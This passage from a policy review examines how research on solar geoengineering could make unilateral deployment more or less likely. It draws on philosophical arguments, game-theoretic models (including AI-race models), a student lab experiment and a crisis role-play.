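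Möller and Young think scholars should assume rivalry instead of treating a "rogue" state as an exception in a cooperative world. They reject the common view that solar geoengineering cannot be a weapon because nobody can aim it precisely and it would hurt its user. A state can also use a technology as a weapon by threatening to deploy it or withhold it, and some nuclear-armed states repeatedly threaten to use weapons that would be disastrous for themselves. Möller and Young cite a 2023 Pentagon document that lists technology and the geophysical environment among the instruments of national power as a sign of how military planners think.

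If they are right, research can have the opposite effect from the one Victor hoped for. Evidence that spraying would ruin a neighbour's harvest gives a cooperative government a reason not to spray, but it gives a government that wants leverage a more credible threat. Evidence of harm at home should restrain both, unless the government that wants leverage is willing to accept that harm.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A nuclear threat works partly because the damage would be immediate and obvious, but spraying would act much more slowly, and scientists might never agree on whether it had caused a particular drought. A government would find it hard to win concessions with a threat whose results neither side could predict. Research on monitoring ought to discourage secret use, but it could also make open coercion easier, because better forecasts and attribution would remove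 some of that uncertainty.

### Legitimacy

A government that has already decided to act may still want scientific support. Möller and Young point to the Covid pandemic, when governments used science to justify measures they also wanted for other reasons, such as keeping control or pleasing supporters. Because advisers disagreed, leaders could choose the ones who supported their plans. A large literature on solar geoengineering would offer a similar choice, since it would probably contain a favourable study of most moderate programmes. A leader could quote that study without mentioning the others.

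Open research makes acting alone look more legitimate, because published work by respected scientists is more persuasive than a secret report. But it may also calm a rival that would otherwise suspect the worst. Whether open research is safer than secret research therefore depends partly on the state. A government that mainly fears its rivals may be less likely to act if everyone publishes, whereas one that mainly needs public approval may be more likely to. Legitimacy should matter most where a leader needs the consent of a parliament, courts or allies, while a dictator might deploy the technology without any scientific support.

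### The slippery slope as an argument

Philosophers have tried to set out exactly what an opponent of research has to show. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, reconstructs the argument with an empirical premise, a moral premise and a conclusion:

1. Research into stratospheric aerosol injection will lead to deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against deployment.
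3. Therefore nobody ought to do the research.

In a weaker version of the argument, the moral reasons against deployment are serious but not necessarily decisive. Callies accepts that the reasons are serious but denies that the conclusion follows, because in a bad situation there may be serious reasons both for and against deployment.

Callies doubts both premises of the stronger version. Against the empirical one, he points out that only about one drug compound in nine gets from research to development. A developed technology may also go unused, as when South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. These examples show only that deployment is not inevitable. A one-in-nine chance would still be alarming if the outcome were a single state taking control of the world's climate. Drugs also fail partly because of regulators, and Callies acknowledges that no regulator oversaw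 geoengineering research when he wrote.

As for the moral premise, Callies agrees that there are decisive reasons not to deploy now, when scientists know so little about the effects. But he knew of nobody calling for immediate deployment. An opponent would have to show that deployment would be wrong in any future, including one with severe warming. Whether that is true depends mostly on the technology's effects, and Callies notes the irony that more research may be the only way to discover them.

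If the feared outcome is deployment by one state without the agreement of others, the moral premise becomes easier to defend, because many people who might support an international programme would reject that kind of deployment. But the empirical premise becomes harder to defend, since research would have to lead a state both to deploy the technology and to do so alone.

Callies proposes building in points at which research can be stopped. A regulator could require approval, perhaps by unanimous vote, before a project moved from the laboratory to field trials or from field trials to small-scale deployment. Members of the public could have an official role, as a check on insiders who might fail to stop a project when they should. These measures could limit lock-in where a government respects its own rules. A government that wanted the technology for national advantage could overrule its regulator,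 though doing so quietly would be harder if the approval panel had foreign members.

Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, thinks it may be premature to dismiss the slope, because earlier discussions mix up several causes and describe them in little detail. Tang identifies five ways in which early research could lead to deployment:

- The technology becomes cheaper and better, and people become reluctant to waste what they have spent.
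- Society and policymakers come to see it as normal and legitimate.
- Research changes who holds power.
- Hype builds up around the technology.
- Development advances in small steps that add up.

Tang describes a slope as a process and lock-in as a state it can lead to, where society has built the technology into its existing systems. Tang prefers creating some lock-in in the short term to leaving feedback loops unchecked. That might be sensible if a cautious, shared programme became entrenched, but it would be dangerous if one superpower's programme did.

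Tang claims only that these slopes could occur, and accepts that they may seem unlikely at present. This claim needs little evidence and is not enough to justify a ban, but it does give governments warning signs to watch for, such as falling costs, new lobbies or a change in how ministers talk about the technology. The five headings do not include rivalry between states, which may be the most important process for unilateral action.

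Andow recasts the argument so that it needs less proof than Callies demands and reaches a firmer conclusion than Tang's. On his reading, the momentum that worries opponents need only make the decision to deploy insensitive to moral objections, so that deployment could go ahead whether or not anyone had answered them. He argues that there is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated research programme would create this kind of momentum, with catastrophic results, and that the right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions. He concludes that governments should not set up a serious research programme unless regulation can control the momentum.

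An opponent using this version does not have to show that research would probably lead to deployment. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope or whether later regulation could prevent bad outcomes. Andow replies that the panel should have assessed whether the threat was credible. He does not claim that it is, and he expects the answer to depend heavily on the kind of research.

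The threat from unilateral action is fairly credible. Governments answer mainly to their own citizens, so a national decision may give too little weight to a drought in another country. The precautionary principle is harder to apply. Bodansky and Parker argued in Issues in Science and Technology that opposing even harmless experiments may increase the risks. If ignorance could also credibly lead to catastrophe, the principle supports both avoiding research and doing it. Andow's conclusion partly avoids this problem by allowing research under effective regulation. But regulation that works against lock-in at home might do nothing to reassure a rival abroad.

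### What each side expects of governments

Clark, a philosopher then at Harvard, complains that people on both sides assume governments will behave well at one step of an argument and badly at the next, without explaining the difference.

Clark's example of an argument for research is a 2016 article by Horton and Keith. They argue that the world will probably not cut emissions fast enough, that the poor will suffer most, and that a well-researched programme of solar geoengineering could reduce the harm. Another philosopher, Marion Hourdequin, objected that rich countries which care too little about the poor to cut emissions or pay for adaptation are unlikely to run such a programme for the poor's benefit. Clark thinks Horton and Keith can answer this, because they claim only that the poor might benefit as a by-product of rich countries' self-interest. But she finds another inconsistency.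 Horton and Keith seem to assume that rich countries would continue to cut emissions, but if those countries are self-interested, a cooler climate would give them less reason to do so.

Clark discusses a 2022 letter in which more than 60 scientists and academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wrote that the current world order "seems unfit" to reach agreement on fair and effective control of deployment, but that decarbonising the economy is feasible if governments take the right steps. Clark asks why governments that cannot agree on how to control deployment should manage the enormous task of decarbonisation. The critics could reply that solar geoengineering itself would make governments behave worse, by hiding the damage that motivates them to cut emissions. She finds this plausible but unproven, since some research suggests that learning about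 the technology makes people more committed to cutting emissions. The critics could also admit that they expect emissions cuts to fall short either way, and argue that adding solar geoengineering would make things worse. Clark thinks the debate should be about this comparison between inadequate cuts with and without solar geoengineering.

Both of her examples concern emissions, but arguments about unilateral action can contain the same mistake. A supporter of research may expect a government reckless enough to spray alone to still heed a study of rainfall. A critic may expect Washington to ignore other countries when it runs a research programme but respect them when asked to give up the technology.

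Clark wants both sides to assume that powerful people and organisations will keep pursuing what they think are their own interests, even when they are wrong. The best response also depends on how others behave badly. She imagines ten people who need a dam, five of whom will not help to build it. If those five merely sit and drink coffee, the others should build it without them, but if they steal the materials at night, the others may do better to prepare for the flood separately. Governments that pay for research face a similar choice. If reckless states would ignore the findings, publishing them does little harm and helps everyone else to prepare. If reckless states would use the findings to plan a programme or a threat, there is a case for withholding aircraft designs and the most damaging spraying patterns while publishing the rest.

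## What formal models show about information and unilateral action

Formal models start from assumptions about how governments choose, so they cannot show that governments actually choose that way. They can show which findings would change a decision.

### What enters the decision

In the simplest rule, a state acts alone when

*B* > *C* + *q* × *P*

*B* is the benefit the state expects for itself, minus any harm at home. *C* is the direct cost. *q* is the chance that other states identify it as responsible, and *P* is the penalty they would then impose, such as sanctions.

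Suppose the benefit is 60, the cost 15, the chance of identification 50% and the penalty 100 (all invented numbers). The cost plus the expected penalty is 15 + 50 = 65, slightly more than the benefit, so the state holds back. Research could change each of these four values.

| New research | Change | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence research predicts more drought at home | *B* falls from 60 to 50 | 50 < 65 | Holds back |
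| Consequence research predicts milder side effects at home | *B* rises from 60 to 70 | 70 > 65 | Acts |
| Capability research makes spraying cheaper | *C* falls from 15 to 5 | 60 > 55 | Acts |
| Monitoring research improves detection | *q* rises from 50% to 80% | 60 < 95 | Holds back |

Damage to neighbours is not part of *B*, so it affects the decision only if the neighbours would respond with a larger penalty. Research into monitoring has the most effect on small or covert programmes, because *q* is already close to 100% for a fleet of hundreds of aircraft. Even for a fleet that size, proof of harm might persuade other states to raise the penalty.

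*B* also depends on what will happen if the state does nothing, so worsening heat raises it even without new research. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, model a world economy in which a vulnerable country's credible threat to deploy alone sets off geoengineering. They assume this trigger rather than derive it. They point out that research would change such a country's decision only if it showed that deployment would hurt the country more than continued warming. They also doubt that sanctions would deter a government facing millions of deaths, though they think that government's threat might lead other countries to organise a joint deployment first.

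### The free driver

The rule describes one state, but several states may be able to act, and they may want different amounts of cooling. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, assumed that cooling costs nothing, that nobody can undo it, that no treaty binds anyone and that states do not pay one another to change course. Under these assumptions, each state adds cooling until it has as much as it wants, so the state that wants the most determines the total and the other states get more than they want.

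If three states prefer 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0°C of cooling, the outcome is 1.0°C, the amount the most eager state wants. If research persuades that state to prefer 0.4°C, the outcome falls to 0.5°C, because the second state is now the most eager. If research instead persuades the first two states to want no cooling, the outcome is still 1.0°C. Research reduces the cooling only if it persuades the most eager state to want less, and then no further than the level the next most eager state prefers.

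Findings that raise a state's preference work differently, since any state can become the most eager one. Suppose detailed regional forecasts change the three preferences to 0, 0.3 and 1.4°C. The average stays the same, but the outcome rises from 1.0 to 1.4°C. More precise research on how countries' interests differ can therefore increase unilateral cooling even when the average preference does not change.

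Weitzman proposed that states vote on the level of cooling. He suggested treating each degree of too much cooling as three times as bad as a degree of too little. In his model, the best collective choice is then the level reached under a rule that requires three-quarters of the votes to increase cooling and one-quarter to reduce it. With equal votes, the three states in the first example would settle on 0.2°C. The total loss on Weitzman's measure would be 0.275, compared with 0.975 when the most eager state decides.

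Under this rule, findings matter only if they change the minds of cautious states. Persuading the third state to want 0.4°C instead of 1.0°C would not affect the result. Weitzman called the proposal naive and admitted that he had no good answer to why countries would accept such a limit on their sovereignty. If they will not, research has to influence the government most inclined to act, which may be less willing than others to consider the findings.

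### Countermeasures and agreements

*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) extends a two-state model to include the cost of a programme and the possibility that another state could cancel its effects. A countermeasure might neutralise the sulfate particles, for example by injecting a base, or offset their cooling by releasing a warming gas. Neither kind of countermeasure exists yet.

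In the model, each state loses more the further the temperature is from the one it prefers, and the cost of cooling rises with the square of the amount. With the study's central estimates of costs and benefits, this cost limits a state that cools alone to about 68% of the cooling it would like. If capability research halved the cost, the share would rise to 81%. A state that wanted 3°C of cooling would then impose 2.4°C on everyone instead of 2.0°C.

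The effect of a countermeasure depends on how far the two states disagree. The table applies the study's equations and central estimates to a case in which one state wants 4.2°C of cooling and the other wants none. The last column shows the two states' combined losses from unwanted temperatures and the cost of intervening, scaled so that the total under joint deployment equals 1.

| Outcome | Eager state | Other state | Net cooling | Combined loss |
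|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint deployment | Cools by 0.9°C | Cools by 0.9°C | 1.9°C | 1.0 |
| Unilateral deployment, no countermeasure | Cools by 2.9°C | Does nothing | 2.9°C | 1.4 |
| Moratorium | Does nothing | Does nothing | 0°C | 1.8 |
| Clash, with a countermeasure | Cools by 5.4°C | Warms by 3.7°C | 1.7°C | 3.0 |

Without a countermeasure, the eager state does slightly better by deploying alone than jointly, so it refuses to cooperate. Once the other state has a countermeasure, deploying alone leads to a clash in which each state spends heavily to undo the other's work. Both states would rather accept either treaty, joint deployment or a moratorium, than clash. They disagree about which treaty they prefer, and Heyen and colleagues assume that in such cases they settle on the moratorium.

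The countermeasure prevents unilateral deployment but raises the combined loss from 1.4 to 1.8, because the eager state now suffers the full warming. If the states disagree less, the same threat can push them into joint deployment, which is the best outcome. If they disagree more, even a moratorium is better than letting the eager state decide. At the central estimates, the clash occurs only over a fairly narrow range of disagreement, but the range is wider if countermeasures are far cheaper or far more expensive than cooling.

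These results give some support to the idea that research on countermeasures can act as a deterrent, but they depend on each state knowing what the other wants and believing that the countermeasure would work. The model leaves out war, payments between states and the suspicion that a secret programme might cause, so it cannot show whether McLaren is right to worry that rivals would see defensive research as hostile.

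Agreements can also break down. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) uses a similar two-state model in which cooling and warming both carry a risk of ecological disaster. In its example, one state wants 2°C of cooling and the other wants 1°C of warming. If they act separately, the first cools by 1.67°C and the second warms by 1.33°C, for a net cooling of 0.33°C. If they cooperated, they could reach the same temperature with about a ninth of the total intervention.

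Lehmann found, to his surprise, that agreements become less stable when states think geoengineering is riskier. Fearful states would intervene less if the agreement collapsed, so the collapse is a weaker punishment for cheating. By this reasoning, research that reassures states would make agreements more stable, but it would also make a breakdown worse because states would intervene more.

In Lehmann's model, perceived risk probably has little effect on whether an agreement lasts. The equations imply that it lasts if each state values the next period at no less than *z*/(3*z* + 2) of the present one, where *z* is the perceived risk. That fraction is 0.2 when *z* is 1, and it stays below one third however large the risk. Most governments probably care about next year at least a third as much as this one, so in this model they would keep the agreement whatever research found. The result assumes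 that states see cheating immediately. Lehmann notes that the incentives would change radically if cheating could go unnoticed, which is a reason to value research on monitoring.

### The unilateralist's curse

A free driver acts alone because it wants something different from everyone else, but a state might also act alone because it has made a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that the twenty most technologically advanced nations can each release sulfate aerosols. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the harms would outweigh the benefits, but one concludes the opposite and cools the planet by almost 1°C.

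The most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and with more states making estimates, the most optimistic one is likely to be further from the truth. Suppose that the action is harmful, and that each state has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If *N* states judge independently, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The next table illustrates this formula with hypothetical values, not estimates for any real technology. The true value of acting is −1. Each state's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with the standard deviation shown, and a state acts if its estimate is above zero.

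| Capable states | Standard deviation of error | Chance that a given state misjudges | At least one acts, independent errors | At least one acts, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 29% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 16% | 82% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 9% | 62% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2% | 21% | 2% |

With two capable states and no further research, the chance that somebody acts is 29%. Research that halves the error without making any other state capable reduces that chance to 4%. If the same research also spreads the capability to ten states, the chance falls only to 21%. If it spreads the capability but cuts the error only to 0.75, the chance more than doubles, to 62%. With ten capable states, the error has to fall below about 0.55 before the chance drops below the original 29%.

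The calculation strengthens the case for publishing forecasts, but not for publishing aircraft designs. It also suggests assessing a project that produces both by how much it improves governments' judgement and how many governments it makes able to act alone.

Shared research could also help by making states' errors more alike. In the extreme case, if all the states rely on the same studies, ten states are no more likely to produce a mistaken deployment than one. States could reduce the risk further by combining separate evidence. Two states that each start with an error of 1 could cut the chance of a mistake from 29% to 8% by averaging their estimates, provided that their errors are independent and both report honestly. But a flaw in a shared study would mislead every government at once, leaving nobody to object.

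Bostrom and colleagues doubt that sharing information will always be enough, because people often still disagree after thorough briefings. Sharing can also be the risky act. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm. Similarly, a single laboratory could release an aircraft design or a spraying method that every other laboratory had decided to withhold.

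States could also correct for the curse by being more cautious. A government that is alone in wanting to act should suspect that its estimate is the most optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, harm and benefit are equally likely at the outset, and if only one state is capable, it should act whenever its evidence is positive. If two states are capable, each should act only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and if four are capable, the threshold rises to 1. A majority vote would have a similar effect, but a state might vote while intending to act whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider excluding such a state.

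All these remedies rely on every state wanting what is best for the world. Suppose instead that acting is worth +1 to one state but harms the others. If that state's estimate of the value has an error of 1, it correctly judges 84% of the time that it would gain by acting. If research halves the error, the figure rises to 98%. In this case, better information makes unilateral action more likely, and only a penalty or an offer from other states would prevent it.

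The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action is usually beneficial, which would make the curse matter less. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may have been true historically. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. But they say that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. Neither point settles the matter for solar geoengineering, because nobody knows whether the true value of a given programme is positive or negative. If it is positive, having several capable states makes useful action more likely.

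### What a government would do without the research

The same study can make one government more likely to act and another less likely, depending on what each would have done without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of severe warming and a 60% chance that spraying is safe. A government would consider spraying only if the warming were severe, and it would learn for certain from research whether spraying was safe.

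A cautious government would never spray without knowing whether the method is harmful. Research raises its chance of spraying from zero to 30%, which is the 50% chance of severe warming multiplied by the 60% chance that the method proves harmless. A government willing to gamble would spray without research whenever the warming was severe. Research lowers its chance of spraying from 50% to 30%, because the government would hold back if the method proved harmful.

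Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017) obtained both results in *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?*, using a fuller model, though it has no rival states. In the model, the first generation decides whether to study solar radiation management, the second decides how much to cut emissions, and the third decides whether to deploy it. The research is "open-ended" in that it may show the method to be either safe or harmful. All three generations have the same preferences about deployment.

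In the main version of the model, research costs little, so the second generation does it if the first has not. Either way, the third generation knows whether the method is safe. Early research still makes deployment more likely, because the second generation sees the results before it decides on emissions. If it learns that the method is safe, it cuts emissions less, which makes severe warming, and therefore deployment, more likely. Quaas and colleagues call this a "slippery slope", but it results from people responding sensibly to good news, not from lobbies, careers or wasted investment.

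The result can reverse if the second generation does no research and the third would deploy without research. Early research may then make deployment less likely, especially if the method will probably prove harmful. This is close to Bodansky and Parker's fear that ignorant, panicked states will leap from a "cliff edge". Their argument holds only if governments would deploy without knowing the effects. If governments would hold back instead, blocking research keeps the chance of deployment low.

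In the model by Quaas and colleagues, the third generation deploys the method only when it expects to benefit, so they do not treat a higher chance of deployment as a reason to avoid research. They find that refusing even free research can make sense, but only if two conditions hold. The first is that the first generation cares more about the distant future, relative to the near future, than the second generation will when it decides. The first generation may then prefer to leave the second uncertain so that it cuts emissions more. The second condition is that bad news about the method does not cause emissions cuts so large that the research reduces expected climate damage anyway.

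These conditions are demanding, but the model omits the main danger of unilateral action. Each generation acts as a single decision-maker for the world, so nobody deploys the technology for their own benefit while harming others. An earlier paper, *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks* (Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz, 2013), relaxes the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. In its model, one generation decides whether to develop the technology for the next. According to Quaas and colleagues, the first generation may choose not to develop it if the second is strongly biased towards deployment and development is expensive enough.

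Research also plays a different role in the two models. In the 2013 model it creates the capability, whereas in the 2017 model it only reveals the effects of a method people can already deploy. A government deciding what to publish today faces a similar choice, with foreign governments in place of later generations.

### Information in a technology race

In solar geoengineering, a second state can add to what the first has done or try to cancel it, but with some weapons or advanced AI, being first might bring a lasting advantage. Several models cover how rivals in such a race behave when they know more about each other.

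*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to develop AI in which the competitor with the best performance always wins. In the model, when enmity is high, the race is more dangerous if everyone's capability is public than if each side knows only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races in which luck also affects who wins.

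In the extended model, two states start with different capabilities and choose how much to spend on safety. Spending more on safety reduces a state's performance in the race. The winner uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that hurts both states equally. If there is no disaster, the loser gets a smaller reward than the winner, and the greater the enmity between the states, the smaller that reward.

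Learning about a rival can make states more or less careful, depending on how large a gap they discover. If the gap is wide, they compete less, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, while the laggard has little to gain from recklessness. If they are close, they neglect safety to compete. When performance alone decides the outcome and capabilities are public, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. With enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.45 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90% chance.

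If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot tell whether the race is close. Strong states then tend to play safe and weak ones tend to take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In their worked example, the two are equally dangerous when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, public information is safer.

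In the paper's example, for most levels of luck, states are safest when they do not know even their own capability, though real governments usually know more than that. In practice, openness about progress should reduce risk early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, but could make rivals more reckless later, when they are close and the remaining steps are clear.

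Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping the United States would give up the race. American officials believed they were far behind but could not verify it, and they built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, was public proof of Soviet progress in a close race, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme.

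The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and the United States sped up both times, once because it could not see its rival's progress and once because it could see it. In the model, somebody always wins the race and uses the technology, so the model helps explain how carefully they do so but provides little evidence about whether a state will act.

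### When safer technology increases the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can refrain from using a technology as they gradually learn more about it. In each period, either state can use it at once or wait to understand the risks better. A more powerful version gives its user a better chance of winning but also makes a shared disaster more likely.

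Safety research makes any given version of a technology less dangerous, but it may also lead a state to use a version it would otherwise have left alone. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect risk compensation. Suppose a state will not use a technology with a 30% chance of disaster but will accept 10%. Research that reduces the danger from 30% to 10% raises the actual risk from zero to 10%, because the state now goes ahead. Further research that reduces it to 2% makes the world safer, but still less safe than when nobody used the technology.

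Bitter enemies may already be willing to use dangerous versions of a technology, so safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk between them. An improvement has to be larger to reduce the risk between milder rivals who are still holding back. Solar geoengineering currently resembles the second case, since no state is deploying it. A particle that did less damage to the ozone layer would make a programme safer but might also remove a government's main reason to wait. Small improvements are therefore the riskiest, unless something other than fear of side effects is holding states back.

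In this model, a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are close. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it may take the risk because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Letting it catch up would then reduce the danger. A leader may therefore have a reason to share knowledge with a rival, but the same help would increase the risk if the rival had been about to give up.

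Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcement, but it works only sometimes. When the rewards for being first are high, whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. For solar geoengineering, a comparable bargain might offer a state climate forecasts and a part in joint research if it agrees not to build a national fleet.

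*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models whether companies developing AI could stop altogether. If the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals also stop. When firms cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, with each carrying on in the hope that the others will quit first. To stop, they need to know what their rivals are doing as well as that the technology is dangerous. In this setting, research on monitoring could therefore restrain them where more research on the danger would not.

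*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between pausing completely and racing to build superintelligence, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. It argues that self-interest could lead them to accept a moratorium. The choice depends partly on how much the winner would gain over the loser and on how certain the countries are about the technology. A leader confident of winning may race, but it has more reason to stop if it is unsure. Research could therefore undermine a pause by showing who is ahead or that the technology is within reach, even if it doesn't make the technology more powerful.

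## Laboratory games, crisis simulations and surveys

Laboratory games use the payoffs of a formal model, but real people make the choices and play for small sums of money. Crisis simulations have no fixed payoffs, and participants negotiate in the role of a government.

### Students as free drivers

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's free-driver prediction on 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna. They grouped the students into 72 teams of two, partly because national decisions are collective and partly because teams usually choose more rationally than individuals. Teammates had a minute or two to discuss each choice and had to agree on it, but could not talk to other teams. The researchers left the climate out of the instructions and used the word "production" for geoengineering.

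Each team began every round with 150 tokens, worth 75 euro cents, and chose how many units to produce, up to 15. A unit cost the team 4 tokens. The units of all the teams in a group added up to one total, which affected everybody. Each team had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10 units, and lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the actual total missed its ideal in either direction. Its earnings in a round were therefore

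150 − 4 × |own units| − 10 × |group total − own ideal|

The teams played ten rounds in pairs and then fifteen in groups of six, in which two teams shared each ideal. In the baseline treatment, they could only add cooling. In the other treatment, they could also choose negative amounts from the sixth round on, down to −15, which cancelled other teams' cooling at the same price per unit.

While the total is below 10, a team that wants 10 gains 10 tokens and pays 4 for each unit it adds, so it should keep adding units until the total reaches 10, whatever the other teams want. The six teams together would earn the most at a total of 6, where they would earn 716 tokens, compared with 620 at a total of 10. The table compares the predictions for groups of six with what the students did. The predicted earnings follow from the payoff rule if teams with the same ideal share the work equally.

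| | Cooling only, predicted | Cooling only, actual | With countermeasures, predicted | With countermeasures, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group total | 10 | 9.8 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Earnings of a team that wants 2 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 33 |
| Earnings of a team that wants 6 | 110 | 109 | 138 | 67 |
| Earnings of a team that wants 10 | 130 | 115 | 50 | 23 |
| Group earnings, as a share of the best possible | 87% | 82% | 67% | 34% |

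Without countermeasures, the students behaved much as Weitzman's model predicts. The teams that wanted the most cooling produced 86% of it and earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted the least. The group would have been better off if they had stopped at 6, but they rarely did. Abatayo and colleagues note that players in many similar experiments are more generous. They suggest that these students were less generous because they decided in teams, started with equal money and met the same opponents repeatedly.

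Countermeasures brought the average total down to 6, the best level for the group, but individual rounds varied widely. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or below in about 23% and 15 or more in about 16%. These misses cost the groups 44% of the best possible earnings, twice as much as they lost on efforts that cancelled out. Theory had predicted the wasted effort but not the misses. Abatayo and colleagues think that teams at both extremes held back to avoid escalation, so no team could predict what the others would do. The losses shrank with practice but never disappeared. When only two teams played, misses cost 8%. Unresolved disagreements inside teams also affected the groups with countermeasures more (16% against 3%), which may explain some of the instability.

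Even the teams in the middle, which should have gained from countermeasures, did worse with them. Countermeasures also made intervention more common. In groups of six, teams intervened in 223 of 540 decisions (41%) without countermeasures and in 472 of 540 (87%) with them.

This looks like evidence against the idea that research on countermeasures would deter a state from acting alone, but the students in this treatment could not sign a treaty or even talk. In the model by Heyen and colleagues, the threat of a clash works by pushing both sides into a treaty. The result shows how damaging a clash might be if deterrence failed. Abatayo and colleagues expected communication to help. They also ran treatments with treaties and with payments between teams, but left those results for a separate paper.

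### What the students already knew

Neither treatment varied what the teams knew. Every team knew all the costs and ideals, the effects were certain, and after each round every team could see what the others had done. The experiment therefore did not test whether research makes unilateral action more or less likely.

It does show that, in this setting, complete knowledge was not enough to restrain the teams that wanted the most cooling. They went ahead even though they knew exactly how much they were costing the others and knew that the others could see who was responsible. But punishing them was expensive in the baseline treatment, because the others could do it only by pushing the total above 10. Each extra unit would have cost the punishing team 14 tokens and taken 10 from each team that wanted 10. The teams that wanted the most cooling also had nothing to learn about harm to themselves,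 the kind of finding most likely to change a government's mind.

A small change to the game would test that case. Suppose each unit also harmed the team that produced it, and nobody knew by how much. If the harm was equally likely to be 0 or 10 tokens, a unit would cost the team 9 tokens on average, including the production cost of 4, and gain it 10. A team interested only in its average earnings would therefore act. If it could learn the true harm first, it would act only when the harm was 0, which is half the time. Now suppose the harm was equally likely to be 0 or 14. A unit would then cost 11 tokens on average, so an uninformed team would hold back, while an informed team would again act half the time. Research would make unilateral action less likely in the first version and more likely in the second, as in the model by Quaas and colleagues. The experiment could show whether people respond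 to findings as the model predicts or ignore bad news once they have a plan.

The game is simple in other respects. Cooling in one round had no effect on the next, so stopping was harmless. All teams were equally large and rich. Abatayo and colleagues note that in reality the risk of military retaliation might limit free driving, while inequality might make it worse, because the regions that will suffer most from warming are also the poorest. The stakes were also small. A team that shared equally with another team the work of raising the total from zero to 10 earned about 40 cents more. Students who would ignore a stranger's loss of 40 cents might not ignore a famine, although a government under pressure at home has stronger reasons to be selfish than the students did.

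### Advising the great powers

Role-playing exercises include much of what the game omits, such as alliances, threats and speeches. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) describes one from a 2019 summer school. The sixteen participants, of seven nationalities, came from universities, campaign groups, government, journalism and business. They worked in two teams, Lynx and Cougar, on the same imagined crisis.

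In the scenario, nine countries vulnerable to climate change, including India, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Australia, reveal in 2040 that they have been secretly spraying for three years. Their programme offsets only 0.1 watts per square metre of warming influence, about a fortieth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. They promise to hold it at that level for two years. If the world has not agreed on a joint programme by then, they will expand their own. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council form a bloc with Germany and Japan and ask a task force of experts how to respond. Russia and Germany strongly oppose solar geoengineering, while several of the others quietly welcome the programme.

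Each team played the task force. Lynx treated the programme mainly as a threat to the great powers' position. In public, it would have the Security Council declare deployment without agreement a threat to peace, demand that the nine countries not expand it, and appoint a neutral panel to check. Schenuit and colleagues called Lynx's talk of multilateral governance "a subterfuge to hide a hegemonic power grab". In private, Lynx would try to split the coalition by offering India a permanent seat on the Council. It also considered developing countermeasures.

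Cougar assumed that the great powers of the twentieth century would no longer dominate in 2040. It would denounce the programme publicly but acknowledge the nine countries' suffering in private talks. It wanted an interim body that would bring both sides together for up to four years and then open to all countries. This plan did not assume that anyone would later deploy at scale. Cougar also wanted an independent scientific programme to study the effects and monitor the atmosphere, so that all governments would have the same information.

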